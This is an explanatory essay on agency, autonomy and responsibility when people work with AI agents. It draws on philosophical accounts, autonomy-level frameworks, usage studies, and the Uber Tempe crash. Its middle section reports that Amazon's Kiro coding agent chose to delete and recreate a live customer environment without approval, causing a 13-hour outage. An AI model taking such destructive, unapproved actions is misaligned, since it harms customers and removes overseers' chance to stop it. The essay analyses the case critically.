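# Autonomy, agency and responsibility when people and AI agents work together

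## What agency, autonomy and responsibility mean

Philosophers, lawyers and managers have long applied the concepts of agency, autonomy and responsibility to people and organisations, and researchers now apply them to AI agents as well. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to act. Roughly, agency concerns who or what can act, autonomy concerns how far it acts without anyone else's involvement, and responsibility concerns who must answer for the result. A competent adult working alone usually has all three, so everyday speech has little need to separate the words. People in an office often have one without the others, whether or not they work with AI.

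Suppose a manager asks a new employee to book a venue for the company's annual dinner. The employee has a phone, a login to the booking system and a company card, so she can book a venue. She may choose any hall under £5,000 without showing anyone the contract first. If the contract turns out badly, the manager has to explain it to the finance director.

If the company cancels the employee's card and login, she can still compare halls unsupervised and recommend one, but she cannot book, and the manager still answers for the dinner. If she keeps the card and login but the manager insists on reading every contract before she signs, she has the same means to book but less freedom from checks. If the finance director instead moves the dinner to the head of events, the employee books the same hall in the same way, but the head of events answers for it. None of these changes forces another, though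 they interact in practice, since a manager who never sees the contracts will find it harder to explain one.

### Agency

Philosophers commonly take agency to be the capacity for intentional action. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes agency in this sense its first condition for being a person. On this view, whether something is an agent depends on what makes an action intentional.

G. E. M. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate this with a man sketching a robot. He is moving the pencil to draw a robot, and he is drawing the robot to show his enthusiasm for the subject. He can say this without watching his own hand, though he would have to watch a stranger's hand to say what the stranger was doing. Anscombe called this knowledge of one's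 own actions practical knowledge. The same question does not apply to a blink, which has a cause but no reason that the person who blinked could give.

Donald Davidson added in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reason for which someone acts must also be a cause of the action. An employee might have two good reasons for booking a hall, that it is cheap and that it is near her flat, but act on only one of them. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the want and belief that together caused her action. He later raised a difficulty for his own view. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip fails. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the want and belief must cause it in the right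 way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify what that way is.

On either account, agency requires something like beliefs, wants or a grasp of one's own purposes, and whether any software has these is disputed. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines agency in a way that doesn't depend on settling that dispute. An agent is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its states change). Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at. For example, a spam filter that improves with use counts as adaptable for someone who sees only the inbox, because its rules for sorting mail change over the months. It does not count as adaptable for an engineer reading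 the code, because the procedure that updates those rules is itself a fixed rule.

Floridi and Sanders also allowed that such a system could be a moral agent, in that its actions can be good or evil, without having free will or mental states and without being responsible for anything. Their account therefore separates moral agency from responsibility. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) objects that the account leaves out goals. This omission matters in practice because goals are mostly what people hand over when they share work with a machine.

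Recent accounts bring goals back into the definition of agency and treat agency as a matter of degree. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes an "agency profile" with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Minimal goal-directedness is easy to meet. A system has a goal in this sense if attributing one to it helps to predict what it does, so a bacterium avoiding a noxious substance qualifies, as does a chess program going after the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it does not keep seeking out any particular state. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation, and planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long stretch of time. Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons in the full sense if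 it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Because the profile does not combine the dimensions into a single score, there may be no answer to whether one system has more agency overall than another. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, who can communicate only by moving the eyes, ranks high on every dimension except efficacy.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write with regulators in mind and do not require an agent to have human-like mental states. They describe agents along four dimensions, which are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They grade autonomy on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are a simulation, a world it can reach only through people, or the physical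 world, which it can act on directly. A system with constrained powers in the physical world and one with intermediate powers that has to work through people both get E.3, on a scale that runs to E.5. Goal complexity grows with the number of steps, choices and sub-goals, from switching off a light to setting a country's interest rate. Generality is the range of domains in which the system can operate. The same model can therefore have very different profiles, depending on the tools people give it and where they use it.

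Autonomy appears in both lists as a part of agency, as it did for Floridi and Sanders. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list it as the last of seven capacities, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) includes "independent operation" among its three dimensions. This makes it easy to use the two words as synonyms. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably and explains that autonomy is the only component of agency its scenarios vary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in their section on autonomy, describe *agency* as the capacity to act without external direction or control.

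A measure of agency that rises as oversight falls is useful to people who write rules for AI systems, because they want to know how much control humans still have. But such a measure can change when the system itself has not. Dung, for example, grades efficacy partly by how far a human has to be in the control loop. An AI agent that needs a person to approve each payment therefore has less efficacy than it would without that check, even though the software is the same.

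Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, try to separate agency from autonomy. They consider many factory robots highly autonomous because the robots run for long periods without an operator, but deny them agency because each robot does one thing in one place and affects only the product in front of it. On their account, agency increases with underspecification (the system gets a goal without instructions for reaching it), direct impact on the world, goal-directedness and long-term planning. For example, a search engine returns links for the user to read and compile, while a more agentic system takes a topic and returns a finished literature review. The separation is incomplete, because "direct impact" means impact without a human in the loop, so agency, like autonomy, still depends partly on how little human oversight there is.

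The seventh capacity on Chai and Railton's list is the capacity to exercise the other six without external control, which suggests that autonomy is a way of exercising agency rather than a part of it. Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal by acting on the world, and in this sense it does not imply consciousness or moral understanding. Autonomy is the extent to which a system or a worker operates without another party's involvement. An AI agent that can move money but waits for approval every time has a fair amount of agency and very little autonomy.

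### Autonomy

Philosophers have usually used "autonomy" in a grander sense, to mean self-government, or acting on principles or values that are one's own. For Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a will is autonomous when it acts on a law that it gives itself and could will for everyone, rather than on another's orders or its own inclinations. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), examined the structure of a person's desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire that he disowns. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later philosophers built theories of autonomy on the idea.

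Operating unsupervised is different from governing oneself, and either can occur without the other. A prisoner who refuses to sign a false confession governs herself, though guards control nearly everything else she does. A driverless train operates unsupervised but has no principles to act on. Confusing the two senses of autonomy does some harm, because in the Kantian tradition self-government is what makes a being subject to moral demands. Someone who reads that software is "autonomous" may half-consciously conclude that it can be blamed, when the word in its engineering sense means only that the software ran without supervision.

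Organisations use the word in another sense, for the discretion that a job gives the worker over when and how to do the work. The organisational psychologists J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham treated autonomy as a property of jobs in this way in *Motivation through the Design of Work* (1976). Having discretion is different from being unsupervised. A night watchman who walks a fixed route alone has almost no discretion, although no supervisor is in sight. A chef in an open kitchen decides nearly everything about the food while the owner and customers watch. Like the watchman, the factory robot has almost no discretion. Neither does the employee if the manager tells her to book the Assembly Rooms for 14 June at the listed price, even if no one ever looks at the contract.

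For machines, discretion corresponds closely to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification, and it should be considered separately from oversight. A person who tells an AI agent to "tidy up the customer database" and then watches every step gives it wide discretion under close supervision. A person who schedules a fixed script to run at night gives it little discretion and little supervision. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents, quotes one that distinguishes technical from decisional autonomy. A system may work through every loan application without human help but still only advise, because a person makes the decision.

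Dung counts a being as minimally autonomous only if it can start acting on its own, and observes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, whereas an animal acts unprompted. This test works for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. An AI agent that someone starts once and leaves running for a weekend falls between these two cases, and most of what people worry about happens after the start.

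### Responsibility

"Responsible" has the most meanings of the three words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated several of them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his ship, in the sense that it was his job. He drank every night of the voyage and lost the ship. He insisted that an exceptional storm was responsible, meaning only that it caused the loss. Doctors found him responsible for his actions because he had the ordinary capacity to understand and control what he was doing. The courts held him legally responsible for negligence and for the losses. Whatever the courts did, he was also morally responsible for the deaths.

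Hart sorted uses of "responsibility" into role-responsibility, causal responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability, which may be legal or moral. In practice these senses overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes responsibility as intertwined with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role and causality, and notes that it concerns both who was at fault in the past and what someone ought to do in the future.

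Suppose the hall turns out to have no licence to serve alcohol. The employee is causally responsible for the dry dinner, because it would not have happened if she hadn't signed for that hall. The manager is responsible by role. The company is legally liable for the hire fee under the contract, and would be even if everyone involved had acted faultlessly. These facts don't settle whether anyone is morally responsible.

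To decide whether someone is responsible for a harm, philosophers usually look for two conditions, both of which go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The person must have had control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing. Someone who says "I was pushed" is denying control, and someone who says "I had no idea it was loaded" is denying knowledge. Either plea, if true, generally excuses the person, but not always, because the conditions can apply to a time before the harm. Aristotle mentions laws that double the penalty for offences committed when drunk, on the ground that the offender could have stayed sober and his drinking caused his ignorance. Similarly, ignorance about the licence does not excuse a manager who never asked and could have found out with one phone call.

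This backward tracing matters for people who work with AI agents. A person may have had no chance to stop an agent when it deleted a file, but full control a week earlier, when she decided what it could delete. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, however far back one looks.

Answerability also differs from accountability. Someone is answerable for an action if others can properly ask for her reasons. The employee is answerable for choosing one hall over another, because she weighed them and can explain how. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. The manager is accountable in this way to the finance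 director. She may be accountable for a choice whose reasons only the employee knows, in which case she has to ask the employee. An owner with no one above him may be answerable for his decisions but have no forum that can make him explain them.

### Authority and delegation

Authority is the recognised right to make a decision, which is different from the ability to carry it out. The employee's card may work for purchases of up to £20,000 even though she only has authority to spend up to £5,000. Delegating means giving another party a task and some authority to carry it out.

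According to an old management maxim, one can delegate authority but never responsibility. The manager does keep her own responsibility when she delegates the booking, but the employee also becomes responsible to her for how she handles it. The manager still owes the dinner to the finance director, and no agreement with the employee can cancel that duty. He could release her from it, as he did when he moved the dinner to the head of events. The manager also still makes choices that affect the result, such as whom to ask, what to say about the budget and whether to glance at the contract. She can be to blame for those choices because she controls them and can know what follows from them. If the employee had known about the licence and hidden it, the manager would be less to blame, perhaps not at all, but she would still have to explain what happened to the finance director.

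Legal responsibility can extend beyond the person who acted. Employers are commonly liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of the job, even when the employer did nothing wrong. They can also be liable for their own negligence in hiring, which is the example Chan and colleagues use. A contract that an employee signs within her authority binds the company. A contract beyond her authority can also bind it if the company led the other side to believe that she had that authority.

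In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Principal–agent theory studies the difficulties that arise because the agent has different incentives, knows things the principal does not, and works without detailed instructions. Chan and colleagues treat humans as principals and algorithmic systems as agents. The comparison works well for information and instructions, but less well for authority. An employee can recognise the limits of her authority, and the company can dismiss her if she ignores them. An AI agent has permissions, which are abilities that somebody enabled, but the right to decide remains with the people who enabled them, if they had that right themselves.

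Industry definitions of AI agents draw on several of these ideas. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and compares those of two leading developers. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (LLMs are large language models, the text-trained systems on which most such agents run). OpenAI's definition combines unsupervised operation with acting for a principal, while Anthropic's is mostly about discretion over the next step, so a product could meet one definition but not the other.

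A hybrid team is a group in which people and AI agents both do part of the work. In an all-human team, people often act without knowing the full reasons for what they do, and this causes little difficulty. In Zhang and Varshney's example, a sailor hauling on a line in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but somebody aboard does, and the sailor can explain his action by deferring to that person's knowledge. They argue that no one can defer to an AI system in this way, because it has no consciousness and so no understanding. The argument depends heavily on the premise that AI systems lack consciousness, which they mostly take for granted, but part of it holds without that premise. If the man sketching the robot had an AI tool draw the arm, and someone asks why he shaded it like that, he may only be able to say that it came out that way. A hybrid team can therefore produce work about which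 some "Why?" questions have no ready human answer, whether or not machines are conscious.

### Whether to call AI systems agents at all

Some philosophers would reject many of the uses of "agent" above. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium at which IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, asked philosophers and AI researchers whether the term fits AI systems. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argued that large language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they reproduce statistical patterns in language and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Behaving like agents, she argued, does not show that they are agents. She thought the more immediate danger was that people would treat them as agents anyway and trust them in the wrong ways. Xabier Barandiaran, of the University of the Basque Country, also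 argued that current AI systems are not agents. On his view, a genuine agent actively maintains itself through its interactions with its surroundings, as living things do, so that some outcomes matter to it. He suggested describing current AI systems as "intelligence without agency". Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also wants AI researchers to use the term more narrowly, closer to the way philosophers use it.

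Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, of McGill University, also argued at the symposium that the goals of AI systems come from outside. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the employee's goal also came from outside, and she is clearly an agent when she books the hall. Cossette-Lefebvre could rightly reply that the employee, unlike the software, took the job for her own ends and could quit. But that is a difference in self-government, and the software still pursues a goal by acting on the world.

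Chan and colleagues, by contrast, defend describing AI systems as having agency because they think avoiding the word encourages the mistaken belief that the people who build a system fully control what it does. They take seriously the critics who call AI agency a myth that hides human choices and labour, but they argue that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are handing over their own. They also hold that attributing agency to a system does not reduce human responsibility, since principals can answer for what their agents do.

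Much of this disagreement is probably about the meaning of the word "agency". At the symposium, Jeff Sebo of New York University proposed distinguishing minimal agency (goal-directed, adaptive behaviour), intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them). Hattiangadi argues mainly against intentional agency, while Chan and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, claim something near the minimal kind, so they can all be right. Barandiaran's objection is harder to resolve this way, because he sets conditions on even basic agency that no current software meets. Whether self-maintenance should be one of those conditions is a real disagreement about what agency is.

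The worry about misleading people is partly empirical. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, of the Université du Québec à Montréal, presented research at the same symposium suggesting that making a system more transparent and explainable does not necessarily stop users from seeing it as a reasoner, and may even strengthen that impression. If explanation has so little effect, changing the vocabulary might not do much either, though no one at the symposium seems to have tested that.

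The thin sense of agency is enough for working out who must answer when a shared task goes wrong, provided that no one takes it to mean more than that the software did something. Software can be an agent in this sense even if it could never be a fit target for blame. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. If that is correct, there would be no point in reprimanding an AI agent that booked the hall, chose the menu and overspent the budget.

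## Amazon's coding agent, 2025: being able to act and being allowed to act unsupervised

An employee whose company card has a £20,000 limit can spend more than the £5,000 she is authorised to spend. In December 2025, a similar gap between ability and authority caused trouble at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, when a coding agent used it. The agent was Kiro, which Amazon launched that July, sells to customers and uses itself. A user describes what he wants in ordinary language, and Kiro plans the work, writes the code and runs the commands.

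The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources the system runs on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the newspaper's report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The article adds that AWS would normally require a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers did not need anyone's approval. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and that the company had seen at least two such outages, which the employee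 called "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal almost at once, writing that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The incident affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and no customers had inquired about it. Someone had misconfigured a role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand. It had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

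Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". This dispute was fairly narrow, since a spokesperson told GeekWire, after it published *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. In its published statement, the company did not contest that Kiro had deleted the environment, that the interruption had lasted 13 hours (though it called the event "brief") or that no second person had approved the change. The account of the deletion comes from unnamed sources, but Amazon disputed only smaller points.

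Afterwards, AWS trained its staff and began requiring a second engineer to check before anyone gets access to live production systems.

### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency from autonomy. They define agency as the ability to form an intention for an action and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts the action. They define autonomy as how far the developers have designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent. Adding an approval step therefore lowers an agent's autonomy without changing its agency.

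Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents. One can only send sums to a calculator, but it runs continuously and works through large volumes of them with nobody watching, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it goes on, so it has more agency and less autonomy. They want agency and autonomy treated separately because people can then control an agent in two ways, by taking away its tools or by making it ask before it continues.

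To show that autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed, they give one agent with one set of tools the same request at each of five levels of autonomy. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The levels differ in the user's role.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who controls the work throughout. She plans the research and does most of it herself, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked and completes lines of code as she types. The agent may propose an action but carries it out only after she approves.

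At level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it directly, and they divide the tasks; she might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. She can change anything the agent writes, and if it starts citing papers that don't exist, she can take over its tasks.

A level 3 user is a *consultant*, and the agent leads. It asks her which literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. She can comment, pause the work and ask for steps to be redone, but she may be unable to edit the output or take control. To remove a step from the plan, she has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan.

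At level 4 she is an *approver*. The agent contacts her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, and she can specify beforehand which actions need her approval. A level 3 agent might ask what she wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it.

At level 5, the user is an *observer*, who can only read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as an agent in a closed simulation.

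In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as a reference point for its own levels. At the bottom, the human makes and carries out every decision. At the top, the computer acts by itself and informs the human only if it decides to. The middle levels matter most for a tool like Kiro. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human time to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank graded how a single decision is made, while Feng and colleagues describe a working relationship that may last for hours and contain hundreds of decisions, so an agent can move between levels on the older scale from one minute to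 the next.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body should issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its score reached a chosen threshold, it would count as level 5. If not, they would add approvals, then consultation and so on, until it reached the threshold. This test seems to make an agent's level depend on its capability after all. An agent designed to run alone, without ever asking for anything, would get a lower level if it usually failed the tasks.

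A certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings changed, because a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, creates new situations in which the agent may need to ask. This rule is sensible but would be hard to apply to an agent that works with its user's permissions. Kiro's access depends on who is logged in, so one certificate for the product could not cover the engineer whose role had broader permissions than Amazon expected.

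### What an agent can do and what it may do

Companies are used to separating competence from authority when they manage people. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), a proposal from ExxonMobil staff, applies the same separation to AI agents. It gives each agent a capability level, from C1 to C5, for how well it can reason, plan and use tools, and an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, for how much the organisation authorises it to do alone.

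The capability rating comes first and sets a ceiling on how much autonomy an agent may be allowed. "Advanced AI coding agents" are rated C4, which permits autonomy of up to A4. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether actions can be reversed and who would be accountable, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person calls on the agent for one small task at a time, the application has to be redesigned.

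At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts, but each action must have human approval, be reversible, or have some other limit on the damage it can do. At A4 people set the goals and limits in advance and no longer approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible. At A5 they set only the policy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. They describe a data-engineering agent at their own company that reviewers rated as highly capable but that was deliberately held to a lower level of autonomy.

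Zheng and colleagues complain that earlier schemes often conflate capability with authority. This is hardly fair to Feng and colleagues, who insist that a capable agent can have little autonomy. Zheng and colleagues' better and more specific criticism is that Feng's five user roles give an organisation no procedure for deciding which role a particular job calls for, and they supply such a procedure.

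A rule that lets agents take reversible actions without approval should specify how quickly somebody has to be able to reverse them, and what happens to customers in the meantime. One example of a reversible action is a coding agent committing changes to a source-control repository, which keeps the earlier versions so that anyone can go back. Kiro's plan was also reversible in a sense, because it included recreating what it deleted, but the service took 13 hours to come back.

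The word "permission" is also ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues use it for what the organisation has authorised, while engineers use it for a setting in a computer system that makes an action possible. The AWS engineer had permission in the second sense to do something that Amazon says it did not expect the engineer to be able to do. "Access" is a clearer word for this second sense. Access fits neither of Zheng and colleagues' two scales, because it doesn't make an agent better at planning or give it a right to do anything. For Feng and colleagues, access is part of agency, since an agent without the credentials to delete an environment cannot carry out an intention to delete it.

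### How much autonomy users grant

Users can often give an agent more or less autonomy than its designers intended. There are no public figures on how often Amazon's engineers let Kiro run without approvals, but Anthropic has published figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default also asks the user to approve each action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic takes this to mean that users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something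 goes wrong.

That reading is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start. Anthropic points out that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it. Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than approving. It works well for a series of code edits, which the user can stop halfway and undo. If an agent is deleting a live system, the user has to notice within seconds, and a 9% interruption rate doesn't show how many interruptions came in time.

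The longest turns also grew. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, though it should have jumped with each new model if autonomy depended only on how good the models were. This fits Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy can change while capability stays the same. The evidence is indirect, however, because the number of users and their tasks were also changing. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January.

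Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved less often in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%), probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement, so the true figures for oversight are probably lower.

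While these studies measure whether people watch the agent, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It separates planning decisions, such as the aim, the general approach and the test of when the work is finished, from execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. The average rose to about 16 when the agent also made most of the planning decisions.

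Choosing to "delete and recreate" was a planning decision in Anthropic's terms, because it is an approach. But an engineer who has asked for a problem to be fixed may see it as a detail of the fix, which users mostly leave to the agent. Users can therefore hand over a very important decision while believing they have kept the important ones for themselves.

### The level intended and the level in force

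Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action". But in Kiro's current *Privacy and security* documentation, which Amazon updated in August 2026, the default mode is "Autopilot", in which Kiro changes most files immediately and the user can review the changes afterwards. In "Supervised" mode, Kiro stops after each turn that changed files, and the user accepts or rejects the changes. Amazon states that the agent has the same capabilities and access in both modes, and that they differ only in review. Switching between them therefore comes close to changing only Kiro's autonomy, in Feng and colleagues' sense, and not its agency.

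In either mode, Kiro asks before running a command unless the user has put it on a list of trusted commands. A user can trust every command by entering a single asterisk on that list. The command-line version has a similar setting that trusts all tools at once. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, Amazon tells users not to turn that setting on in production environments. Amazon also warns there that Kiro could, for example, shut down rented servers when asked to "optimize" them.

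These pages date from after the incident and cannot show how the engineer had set up the tool. Deleting a cloud environment normally takes a command or a call to AWS, and Kiro asks before either by default. If the rules were similar in December, either someone approved the deletion when Kiro asked, or someone had already waived the need to ask. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests a waiver, but Amazon's statement leaves both possibilities open.

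Kiro's default made the engineer an approver, and AWS usually required a second person to approve as well, so the intended level for a change as drastic as deleting a live system was at most 4. If the approvals had been waived, the actual level was 5, because Kiro did not have to wait for anyone. If the engineer clicked "yes" without reading, the level was formally still 4, but the approval was the kind of rubber-stamping that Feng and colleagues worry about at that level.

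Even in the first case, though, the engineer could presumably have stopped Kiro, corrected it or finished the job by hand, as a collaborator can. The observer in Feng and colleagues' levels has only a log and an off-switch. Their levels combine what the user is able to do with what the agent waits for the user to do. With Kiro these can differ, since a person may be fully able to step in and still play no part in the one decision that matters.

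Their levels also leave out the second approver. The user is whoever made the request, and a colleague who has to sign off on the change made no request. Yet autonomy can describe a worker as well as a system, and the engineer had more of it without a second approval. Because AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, Kiro got the engineer's permissions and the same freedom from checks. An organisation might reasonably trust an experienced engineer to change a live system alone because of years of good judgement, but it may not have comparable grounds for trusting the agent that the engineer is running.

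### Whether it was "an AI autonomy issue"

Amazon's claim is true if an autonomy issue means an agent escaped its controls. No one has reported that Kiro bypassed an approval prompt or obtained credentials people had not given it. Many readers of a headline about an AI tool deleting part of Amazon's cloud would have imagined such an escape, and Amazon was entitled to correct them.

It is also partly true on Feng and colleagues' definition, which concerns how developers design an agent to behave. Amazon says that Kiro asked for approval by default and that the problem was a role that allowed too much. In Feng and colleagues' terms, that is a problem of agency, because the role widens what the agent can carry out. But their definition also counts against Amazon, because they treat the user's choice of which actions need approval as part of the design of a level 4 agent. A tool that lets users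 waive every approval is therefore designed to run at level 5 whenever they want it to, even if it asks by default.

If the Financial Times's account is right, the claim is false when autonomy means how far a system actually operates without anyone else's involvement. Anthropic uses the word in roughly this way, as a feature of a particular deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product. Kiro chose a drastic plan and carried it out, and by the employee's account the engineers did not intervene. The claim also fails under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, in which an organisation decides how much each agent may do alone. AWS seems to have made that decision only for the engineer.

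Amazon rightly replies that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand. This shows that the role was too broad, but it does not show that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, as Amazon claimed. When someone types a command to delete a system, or writes one into a script, a person has decided on the deletion. Here, as far as anyone has reported, the engineers asked for a change and Kiro came up with the deletion. Amazon calls the broad role the cause, but a less destructive plan or a request for approval that somebody read carefully would also have prevented the outage.

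Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures to support this. The case against unsupervised agents would be much weaker if figures showed that they break things no more often than people do.

The Decoder thought that adding safeguards only after the incidents fit poorly with the claim of user error. But the timing doesn't rule out user error, because companies often add checks after purely human mistakes, and they used peer review to check human programmers' work long before they applied it to AI.

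## The Tempe car crash, 2018: a supervisor held responsible for a machine's driving

In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one, whereas AWS added a second person to check risky changes after its outage. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and the only person on board, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

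The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Just before 10 p.m., it was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. There was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

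| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car keeps its speed |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, either stationary or moving along the next lane | The car keeps its speed |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | The car keeps its speed |
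| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software detects an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | No change | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | An alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so she appeared to be standing still. It also did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross the road. Uber knew that people do this, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them.

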